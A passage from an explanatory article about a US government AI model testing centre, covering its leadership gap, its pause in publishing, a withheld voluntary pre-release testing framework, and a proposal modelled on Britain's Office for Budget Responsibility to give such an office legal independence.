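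The government has explained some of this. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The pause in publishing was to last while officials carried out a new executive order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. A White House spokeswoman described the president's AI policy as "a whole-of-government effort". Some people outside the White House think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

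Fall left because the appointment was temporary, but that does not explain why the post stayed empty for months. The reason for the pause has also weakened. The White House finished the voluntary testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), but the centre was still not publishing in November. Officials did not release the framework either. They later refused to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

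None of these reports shows that anyone changed a test result. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. It might also want to make a company it dislikes look dangerous. Outsiders can't check for either kind of bias while the results are secret. Secrecy also keeps testers from publishing the flaws they find, which could impress future employers.

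Not all AI companies welcomed a weaker centre. Shortly before the pause, OpenAI had called for policymakers to strengthen it. A developer may want a respected public tester because customers trust its findings, or because a federal office is easier to deal with than 50 states.

A legislature can protect an office of this kind. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, set up in 2010, makes the economic forecasts that ministers used to make. By law, it decides how to do its work, has a right to the government information it needs and must publish its forecasts. The chancellor can't dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee. An AI testing office with similar protection could publish a result that embarrassed the government. It would also need a legal right to examine the companies' models, because a developer could otherwise refuse to let it test them.
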